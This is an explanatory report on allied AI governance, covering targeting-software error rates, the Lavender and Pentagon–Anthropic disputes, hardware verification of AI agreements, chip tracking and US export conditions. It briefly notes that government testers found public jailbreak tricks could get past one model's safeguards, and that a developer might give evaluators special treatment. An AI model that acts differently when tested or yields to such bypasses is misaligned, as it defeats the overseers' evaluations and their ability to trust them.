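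The United States has still signed some other texts. In November 2026 it joined nine partners, including Israel, India and the UAE, in a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The declaration is closer to a security standard than a safety standard. The same month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how this would work.

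### When one ally's software chooses another's target

Allies want interoperability, the ability of their forces to share data and use one another's equipment. Shared targeting tools can save time and prevent allies from firing on each other's troops, but they also spread errors. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data, so a mistake in that one tool could now affect several national staffs.

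Suppose country A has a system that searches phone records and drone video for members of an armed group, and country B has the aircraft. A's system flags a man in a particular house as a target. B's crew will release the weapon, so B has its own duty under the law of armed conflict to do what is feasible to verify that he is a lawful target. A tells B that the system is about 99% accurate.

That figure is of little use to B. Suppose the system scans 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 belong to the group. It recognises 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 members and 990 non-members, so more than half of its flags will be wrong, even though it classifies almost 99% of the adults correctly. Because members are rare, even a small error rate among everyone else produces many mistakes.

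Human review can correct this if the reviewers have new information. If they reject 80% of the false nominations and keep all the true ones, 198 of the remaining 1,098 targets (18%) are mistakes. If they see only the data the system already used, they may catch far fewer. If they rejected just 10% of the false nominations, about half the remaining targets would still be wrong.

B could also confirm the error without noticing. It may have given A some of the phone records under an intelligence-sharing agreement. If so, B's analysts will find a match when they check the nomination against their own files, but only because they are comparing a record with itself.

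Before relying on the system, B would therefore need to know what share of its nominations proved wrong in tests on people and conditions similar to those in the current conflict. It would also need to know how the testers established who really was a member, and whether A had changed the software since the tests. For this strike, B would need to see the underlying intelligence and know how old it was and what A's analysts had done to check it.

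A has some good reasons to refuse. An enemy who obtained the test results could learn what A's sensors can and cannot detect, and so how to hide from them. Some of the data may come from a third country that has not agreed to share it, and the software company may treat its methods as trade secrets. A may also have worse reasons, such as fearing that the records would become evidence in court or never having carried out a proper test.

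The shared principles do not settle the disagreement. The Political Declaration calls for documentation that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" can audit, which does not include B's personnel. REAIM encourages states to share their methods of legal review and risk assessment but does not require them to share the results. B could still use REAIM's idea of tested uses to ask whether A had validated the system for this type of target.

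As a compromise, A could let B's experts run cases with known answers through the system and see only its decisions. B could also treat each nomination as a lead and confirm it with its own aircraft or informants, though this would use up much of the time the system was meant to save. If A offered neither test evidence nor the underlying intelligence, B would have a strong case for refusing the strike. Allies have kept such national vetoes in past coalition operations.

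### Israel as a hard case

Israel receives American weapons and military aid, develops advanced military software and has used it in a war with very high civilian casualties. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets based in Israel, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be about 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

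The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave a different account, telling the *Guardian* that they did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law, and that commanders weighed the expected civilian harm before each strike. The IDF had spoken more openly about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites to attack. In 2023 they described it as a way to produce targets quickly.

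Neither account is easy to verify, because the officers were anonymous and no outside body is known to have examined Lavender. The two sides disagree less about whether the software exists than about how much analysts checked its output before a strike. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would do much to resolve that disagreement. Country B would also need records of this kind from country A.

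American law gives Washington only partial means of asking for them. The Leahy law bars US assistance to any unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. It can apply when a unit unlawfully kills civilians, whatever software the unit used to find them. But Lavender was Israel's own system, and a commercial cloud contract that Israel pays for itself is generally not US assistance. Many units may also share one ministry-wide account, which makes it hard to show which unit did what. The law also fits surveillance alone poorly, because it mainly concerns abuses such as torture, disappearances and unlawful killing.

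American officials use end-use monitoring to check that recipients keep and use US defence equipment as agreed. It suits objects that an inspector can count, such as missiles, which have serial numbers and storage sites. Finding an authorised copy of a program does not show an inspector whom it has been used to track. The government can write limits into an export licence for software designed for military use, but ordinary cloud storage and commercial AI models mostly fall outside the arms-export rules.

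Microsoft, a private supplier, did more in 2025. In August the *Guardian*, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Israeli military responded that its agreements with civilian companies were legally supervised. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

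Microsoft could enforce its use limit because it operated the service. It could not have switched off a program running on Israel's own servers, and it had acknowledged earlier that year that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Even on its own cloud, it acted only after journalists had published the story. It relied on its business records and did not read the customer's data. The effect was probably modest. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere, and an Israeli official said the decision had not harmed the military's operational capabilities. Microsoft's other work for Israel continued.

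### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts within 180 days. The strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as intended. It left suppliers little room to set limits on their AI's use that were stricter than the law, though it did not abolish testing or legal review.

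Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to lift its bans on using its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had to be free to use purchased technology for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. That argument has some merit, since commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders. However, the government could have bought from someone else. Instead, on 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) recounts. The government had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

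The military found it hard to stop using Claude. In late March the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing campaign in Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Two courts have since reached opposite results, because the government had used two different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found it telling that Hegseth, days before calling the company a risk, had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology.

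On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two to one. The majority noted that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through how it trained the model. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge replied that Congress had written the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

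For now the second ruling matters more to contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those who rely on Anthropic's models for federal work still face legal risk and disruption. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

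The dispute weakens Washington's position on use limits abroad. If Washington asked an ally to accept a ban on mass surveillance in return for an American model, the ally could repeat the Pentagon's argument that a military customer must be free to do anything lawful. The ally's own law would then set the limit, and it may permit much more than American law does. The appeals court's reasoning also gives allies a reason to be wary of American models. If the Pentagon may fear that a supplier's restrictions will make a weapon fail, so may a Polish or Korean general, who has less influence over the supplier.

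American companies may also become less willing to set limits. In a brief supporting a rehearing, seventeen former national security officials argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Microsoft relied on a limit of this kind when it acted against the Israeli unit, although that customer was a foreign military.

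Requests for testing are easier to defend. "Any lawful use" concerns what a military may do with a system and doesn't address whether the system works, so Washington can ask an ally for error rates, legal reviews and incident reports without contradicting its own contracts. Its refusal to endorse the REAIM document makes even these requests harder, because the document contains most of what Washington would request. The requests would be more persuasive if the United States offered its allies the same evidence about its own targeting software.

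## Verification: how one state could check another's AI programme

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to agreed rules. An ally that received error rates for a partner's targeting software would have to take them on trust unless it could confirm that they came from the system in use. Similarly, a supplier of civilian AI needs a way to check whether a recipient is guarding its chips and testing its models as promised.

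Two studies set out the options in detail. The working paper by Baker and colleagues draws on 18 interviews with experts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. Both concentrate on large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Most of the proposed mechanisms would therefore miss someone running a stolen model on a few dozen chips. Checks on smaller activities would be more intrusive and would need more precise measurements.

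### Three separate questions

A supplier may want to know where its chips are, what they are computing and whether the resulting model is safe, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

A perfect inventory of chips does not show who is renting them or whether a model trained on them is dangerous. A supplier that knew the customer's name would still not know whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one. Even with a complete record of the training, somebody would have to test the model to find out whether it was dangerous.

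Answering the second question requires what researchers call compute accounting. Over 90 days, a data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the agreed rules require a safety test for any training run above 8 million chip-hours, and the operator declares jobs that used 16 million and says the chips were otherwise idle. The remaining 5.6 million chip-hours are too few for such a run. But if inspectors can measure the declared jobs only to within 20%, another 3.2 million could be missing from the account. That makes 8.8 million, so the inspectors cannot rule out a violation. With an error of 10%, the total would be 7.2 million and they could rule one out.

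The third question is partly about identity. A tester has to know that the model under test is the one the developer will release, not a milder version. Baker and colleagues point out that testing the public product is not enough, because it would miss models in secret use and a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them special treatment. Better verification can solve the identity problem, but it cannot improve a poor test. If a model scores below an agreed danger level, somebody still has to show that the level was right.

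All three questions also depend on the supplier knowing which data centres exist, and a state might build a hidden one. Scher and Thiergart think it more reliable to follow chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

### The mechanisms

Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers: features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that take physical measurements, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence. Each layer would combine several mechanisms, so a complete version could detect both false declarations and hidden data centres. Most of the technical layers depend on physical inspections, since somebody has to install the equipment and make sure it stays in place.

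| Mechanism | What it could show | What it could expose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Which code and model a chip ran | Code, data and weights, if the design is weak | Commercial versions on sale; versions that could resist a state only proposed |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Data and weights in transit | Proposed |
| Physical sensors | How much computing a site did | Little from power readings; code and data when inspectors rerun a job | Meters exist; the full method is proposed |
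| Inspections | How many chips a site holds | Layout, security measures and possibly customers | Available now |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the employee discloses | Available now; untested for AI agreements |
| Interviews | Contradictions in the official account | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Available now; untested for AI agreements |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, false declarations, intentions | Anything the agency can obtain | Available now |

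**Features built into chips.** Some of the necessary parts are already on the market. With secure boot, a chip checks that its basic software is genuine before loading it. Confidential Computing, which Nvidia offers, runs code in a protected area of the chip that outsiders cannot read. A verifier could use these features together. The developer would declare a training run, and during the run the chips would keep a protected log that includes digital fingerprints of the code and the weights. The verifier would later compare these with the fingerprints of the declared model. Finally, both sides would load the model and the test into a protected area that releases only the agreed result, so the tester would not see the weights and the developer would not see the questions.

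Reports from the chips themselves would give the verifier the clearest view of what the chips had done. However, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, manufacturers do not usually design commercial versions of this technology to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports. States might have to replace insecure chips before they could rely on these reports.

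A network tap is a device attached to chips that copies the data passing between them during training. Analysts then check whether the declared training job would have produced that data. Because the data can contain parts of the model, the analysis has to take place on a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and neither controls alone.

Sensors give a rougher picture, such as a power meter's estimate of how hard the chips worked. The developer also hands over saved stages of the training run, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches on the trusted cluster to see whether they get the same weights. If they do, and the declared jobs account for the electricity used, the developer would have had little computing capacity left for a secret run. The main advantage of taps and sensors is that engineers could fit them to existing chips, but nobody has yet built trusted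 clusters for this purpose.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious device that places a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or limit which other chips it can exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple limit of this kind, in which 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a much larger training run. The pair estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in under two years.

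**Inspections.** Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and install cameras. This requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. But a single visit proves little. CNAS describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company, installed them in a Malaysian data centre for the inspectors to see and then shipped them to China. Repeated visits at short notice would have made that much harder.

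**Whistleblowers and interviews.** Large AI projects need many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. A whistleblower programme would give them a confidential channel to the verifier and let them disclose only matters covered by the agreed rules. Interviewers could also question engineers separately about the same training run and compare their answers. Both methods can reveal things that sensors can't, such as an order to skip a test. They work less well when few people know about the violation or when those people support it. They can also endanger employees, especially in a state that treats such disclosures as espionage.

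**Intelligence.** This is the only layer that does not depend on an agreement, because a government can gather intelligence without the other state's permission. The findings are hard to share, however. If an agency cannot reveal how it learned of a hidden data centre, other governments must decide whether to believe it without knowing its source.

### Careless allies and determined rivals

A verifier should expect the threats in an allied state to come mostly from carelessness and misconduct by individual companies. A laboratory may skip a test to meet a deadline, or a cloud company may fail to ask who its customers are. The host government usually wants to know about such failures too, and its courts and auditors can help find them.

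The Singapore-based company Megaspeed is an example of a company that may be leaking chips from a friendly state. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that his general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after inspectors could not examine some of its shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. Nvidia and the US Justice Department were still investigating. The case shows why an agreement should specify in advance how a refused inspection will be treated. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can treat non-cooperation as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or the agreement can make refusal itself a violation.

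Fairly simple tools would be enough for threats of this kind. A supplier could combine location checks with surprise inspections, customer records kept by the cloud company, and model tests by a government institute. Commercial chip security would also help, because a careless company is unlikely to take processors apart in a laboratory. Verification is harder where the government owns the operator, as Saudi Arabia owns HUMAIN, because the supplier could not then count on the host government as an independent check and would need its own inspectors.

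A rival state may have the money, engineers and legal authority to run an entire programme in secret. It could spend billions of dollars attacking the chips' security, order its employees to cooperate and punish anyone who talked. Baker and colleagues expect a capable state to get round both the chip features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance sooner, but how much is unclear. No existing mechanism would be enough by itself against such a state.

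Features built into American chips have another weakness in China, where Huawei has become the largest source of AI compute. A log kept by an Nvidia chip does not cover a training run on Huawei chips, so the two countries would also have to supervise each other's chip production. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that representatives of both sides watch the factories and that independent laboratories test a random sample of finished devices.

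They give the example of a manufacturer that slips 1,000 compromised devices into production while inspectors test one device in a thousand. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 compromised devices it would be about 95%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but a poor one against theft of a model, for which a single compromised device might be enough. The chance of finding that device is 0.1%.

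### How six weak layers can make a strong one, or fail to

The case for using several layers is that one may catch a violator who gets past another. A simple calculation shows how much this can help, but its rates are invented because nobody has measured how often these mechanisms would work against a real programme.

If each of six layers catches 40% of violations, and the layers are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that all six miss a violation is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Together they catch about 95% of violations. If each layer also wrongly flags 2% of compliant programmes, the chance that a compliant programme is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

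Suppose inspectors check 1,000 programmes, of which one in twenty is in violation. They catch about 48 of the 50 violators and wrongly flag about 108 of the 950 compliant programmes, so only about 31% of the 156 alarms are true. Violations may be rarer among close allies. If only one programme in a hundred were in violation, about 8% of the alarms would be true, and a supplier that cut off its partners after every alarm would mostly punish compliant ones.

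An alarm should therefore lead to further investigation before any penalty. Inspectors could act only when at least two layers raise an alarm. They would then catch about 77% of violations instead of 95%, but about 88% of the cases they acted on would be actual violations.

These results depend heavily on the layers missing violations independently of one another. The three technical layers might all rely on the same trusted cluster, and a state that corrupted it could defeat all three at once. Whistleblowers and interviewees might be the same few hundred engineers, all under the same threat. The table shows what happens if the layers miss violations together but still raise false alarms independently.

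| How the layers miss violations | Violators caught, out of 50 | Share caught | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent layers | 48 | 95% | 31% |
| Two groups of three, each failing as one | 32 | 64% | 23% |
| All six failing as one | 20 | 40% | 16% |

Layers can also fail together because some violators are more skilful than others. Suppose half the violators are careless and half are careful, and each layer catches 70% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. Each layer still catches 40% on average, but six layers together catch about 73% of all violators and only 47% of the careful ones. If the inspectors wait for two alarms, they catch just 11% of the careful ones. A procedure that treats allies fairly may therefore be far too lenient for a rival.

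A cheating state will choose the violation that the verifier is least able to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of being caught. For this reason, Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. Adding a sixth method of checking known data centres may therefore be worth less than making a first serious attempt to find hidden ones.

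### Checking where chips are

Suppliers have made most progress on the first of the three questions. In the method CNAS describes, a server at a known place sends a short message, or ping, to a chip, which replies. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore after 8 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 800 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China.

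The timing test is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that someone has moved it. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a late reply may only mean that the network is busy. The test gives only a rough location and doesn't show what the chip is computing. It fails if someone extracts the key that identifies the chip and uses it to send replies from somewhere else.

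Nvidia introduced location software for data-centre customers in December 2025, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported the company's assurance that the software had no "kill switch". On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool locates GPUs using server data and signal delays. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance.

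Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 have been smuggled into China. The two figures use different units, but they suggest that the tool still covers only part of the problem. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it profits from the sales that its own checks might stop. At the December hearing, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

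Congress has spent more than a year on a bill that would legally require such checks. The first version, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip the bill covered. A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June set a one-year deadline and called for a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

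The newer wording leaves the method more open, and one draft published by the House Rules Committee would accept regular audits, or certification by an American company that controls the chips, as alternatives to pings. This could suit an ally that dislikes tracking devices. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also calculates from the March text that stronger chip features might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. The same text would require reports to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, separately from any reporting terms in individual export licences.

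By early December the bill was close to passing. The last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but both chambers still had to vote on this one.

The Senate has also passed a bill to reward whistleblowers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines resulting from their information, and that officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House had not yet voted on the bill at that point. Both bills are security standards. The whistleblower bill would not reward an engineer for reporting that a laboratory had hidden a dangerous test result if the laboratory had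 smuggled nothing.

### Testing an ally's models

Britain offers the clearest working example of one state examining another's frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models from American companies, in some cases before release. The institute and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. The two institutes tested whether the models could assist with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. They also found that publicly known tricks could often get past the safeguards of the Anthropic model.

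This answers the third question directly, but only in part. It needs none of the proposed hardware, because the developer gives the testers access to the model and both governments trust the testers to protect what they learn. The developer also gets free expertise on subjects such as biological weapons, about which governments hold secret information that it lacks.

The arrangement relies on voluntary agreements. The institute was set up without a statutory power to demand a model, and the 2024 memorandum in which the British and American governments agreed to cooperate on testing did not bind the companies. A developer can decide which version to provide, how long the testers have and whether they may see the model without its safeguards. The institute cannot order a developer to delay a release. It has less legal power than the EU's AI Office, which can require access, although the British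 institute gained practical experience of testing earlier.

The 2024 evaluations were also short and had limited resources, and the testers warned readers not to treat the results as a full assessment of safety. A test before release does not prove that the company will release the same model or leave it unchanged afterwards. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by repeating some tests on the public version, but they would not detect a different model that the company used only internally.

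Arrangements between the British government and Californian companies may not transfer easily to other states. The companies want good relations with Britain, which has little reason to steal their models. A Chinese institute could not expect the same access, and a Gulf institute might first have to show that it could keep the weights safe. Even among allies, existing practice covers the first and third questions but largely omits the second. Britain can test a model that a company hands over, and Nvidia can locate a chip, but neither method can detect that a data centre is training an undeclared model.

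### The fear of back doors

A back door is a hidden way into a device that lets someone read its data or control it without the owner's consent. If a foreign government requires a manufacturer to modify a chip, recipient states have some reason to worry that the chip contains a back door. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, an encryption device of the 1990s, openly included a means for officials to read private communications. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible back doors, according to an unsigned article in Vietnam Star.

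Another concern, besides secret access, is that a supplier could openly reserve the power to turn chips off. CNAS describes a proposed "offline licence", under which a chip slows down or stops once it has done the amount of work the licence allows. The supplier could then enforce its conditions after export, but a partner would have to renew the licence regularly or lose computing capacity that its banks and hospitals might depend on. Thieves and hostile agencies would also have a reason to attack the licensing system.

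CNAS replies that security chips are already common and can protect their owners. Its main example is the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones, which prevents unauthorised software from running. The comparison shows that engineers can build such a component without giving a government access to private data. But someone who distrusts Apple can buy another phone, whereas a state that distrusts Nvidia may find no equivalent chip on sale.

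Aarne and Petrie propose options better suited to governments that distrust each other. The designers could publish the whole design and justify every choice to foreign experts, or the governments could develop a new design together. Each device could also contain two security processors, one from each side, and lock if they disagreed. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure that protects both. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security features from about 5% of a chip's cost to 10%. Other countries could also rely on the device, provided they did not think the two sides were colluding.

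These replies address the fear of secret access better than the fear of an off switch that the supplier openly controls. Two processors can expose a hidden flaw, but they cannot protect a recipient from a power that the rules expressly give the supplier. The two-processor design also makes the device easier to lock, since either side could refuse to give a matching answer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification tool to enforce the rules. An ally might accept that if it were one of those parties.

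Separating checking from control is more practical for allies. A supplier can check where a chip is without being able to switch it off, and the recipient's own experts could inspect the software to confirm that it cannot disable the chip. Location pings, audits and voluntary model tests would detect most of the carelessness and smuggling that suppliers can reasonably expect from friendly states. If a partner broke the rules, the supplier could withhold the next shipment. This penalty would be slower than switching off chips already delivered, but the partner would be much more likely to accept the checks.

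## Conditions on AI chips: what the United States has asked of its partners

The United States controls shipments of AI chips through export licences, which allow it to withhold future shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence, for which destinations and on what terms. Its rules cover many chips made abroad, including those that TSMC manufactures with American technology, and still apply after export. For example, a company in Singapore that wants to send an Nvidia server on to Malaysia may need permission from BIS.

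BIS often announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, it will normally grant the licence, and under a presumption of denial, it will normally refuse. Most of its AI rules target Country Group D:5, its list of countries under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the number at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2023 BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to the Gulf states, partly out of concern that the chips would end up in China.

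### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

The first detailed conditions for a Gulf partner came through a private company, Microsoft. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. American officials were worried about G42's use of Huawei equipment and its investments in Chinese technology companies. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to accept safeguards on the technology it received.

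Microsoft was responsible for enforcing these promises. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that the company could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. The agreement therefore had a remedy that most political commitments lack, but it relied on one of G42's shareholders to police G42. Microsoft would lose money if a serious breach ended the partnership, so it had reason both to prevent breaches and to play them down.

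The companies announced that G42 would comply with laws on trade, security, "responsible AI" and business integrity. The commitment on responsible AI is the closest that any of the chip arrangements comes to a safety standard. But the parties have not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires G42 to test its models or only to have a policy on responsible use.

The agreement did not replace export licences. In November 2025 Smith wrote that Microsoft had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of 60,400 more.

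### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace such negotiations with published worldwide rules. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, set new controls on chips and on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also created exceptions for buyers that BIS considered low-risk.

The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could import chips without limit: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Every other country received a quota, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

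A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default quota as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could raise its quota by up to 100% if its government made satisfactory security commitments to Washington.

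Companies could also import chips outside the quota. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a buyer's imports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) did not count towards it. Larger companies could apply to become "validated end users", which meant accepting restrictions and reporting to BIS. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could then build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, provided it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and those countries, and no more than 7% in any other country.

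A company from the middle group could obtain a narrower authorisation for specified locations. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), this would give one validated company access to over 300,000 H100s, more than six times its country's default quota. This gave companies a strong incentive to meet the security standards.

The Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American chip measure to a general system of conditional access. Its terms were public, and both governments and companies could obtain more chips by taking steps within their power. But the terms concerned security, so a country could double its quota by preventing smuggling but could not get more chips by testing its models more carefully.

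The groups also divided NATO. Only 12 of the 18 exempted states belong to the alliance, so 19 of its 32 members were left in the middle group. Hughes Hubbard & Reed lists India, Israel, Poland and the UAE as examples of middle-group countries. A Polish company would have had to compete for its country's quota or apply for validation, while a company in neighbouring Germany could have bought freely.

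On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. BIS also complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to the research company Kharon.

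But the department did not repeal the rule for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, to decide whether the May press release was itself a rule and therefore open to review by Congress.

### Licences and deals for the Gulf

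Without a general rule, Washington negotiated with the Gulf states individually. Under a preliminary agreement in May 2025, the UAE might receive up to 500,000 chips a year. In return, it promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home, a new kind of condition unrelated to safety or security. It also promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to prevent diversion. The governments published summaries of these promises but no full agreement.

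On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish, and that BIS would monitor compliance. Its statement is consistent with the terms Chavez had expected, such as American rights of inspection, but does not confirm them.

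The approvals were large by the standards of the abandoned Diffusion Rule. A GB300 has more than twice the rated performance of an H100, so 35,000 of them would have exceeded the rule's default quota for an entire country. The UAE or G42 would have needed additional permission under the rule's published terms, whereas only the two companies and the government knew the terms of the 2025 approvals.

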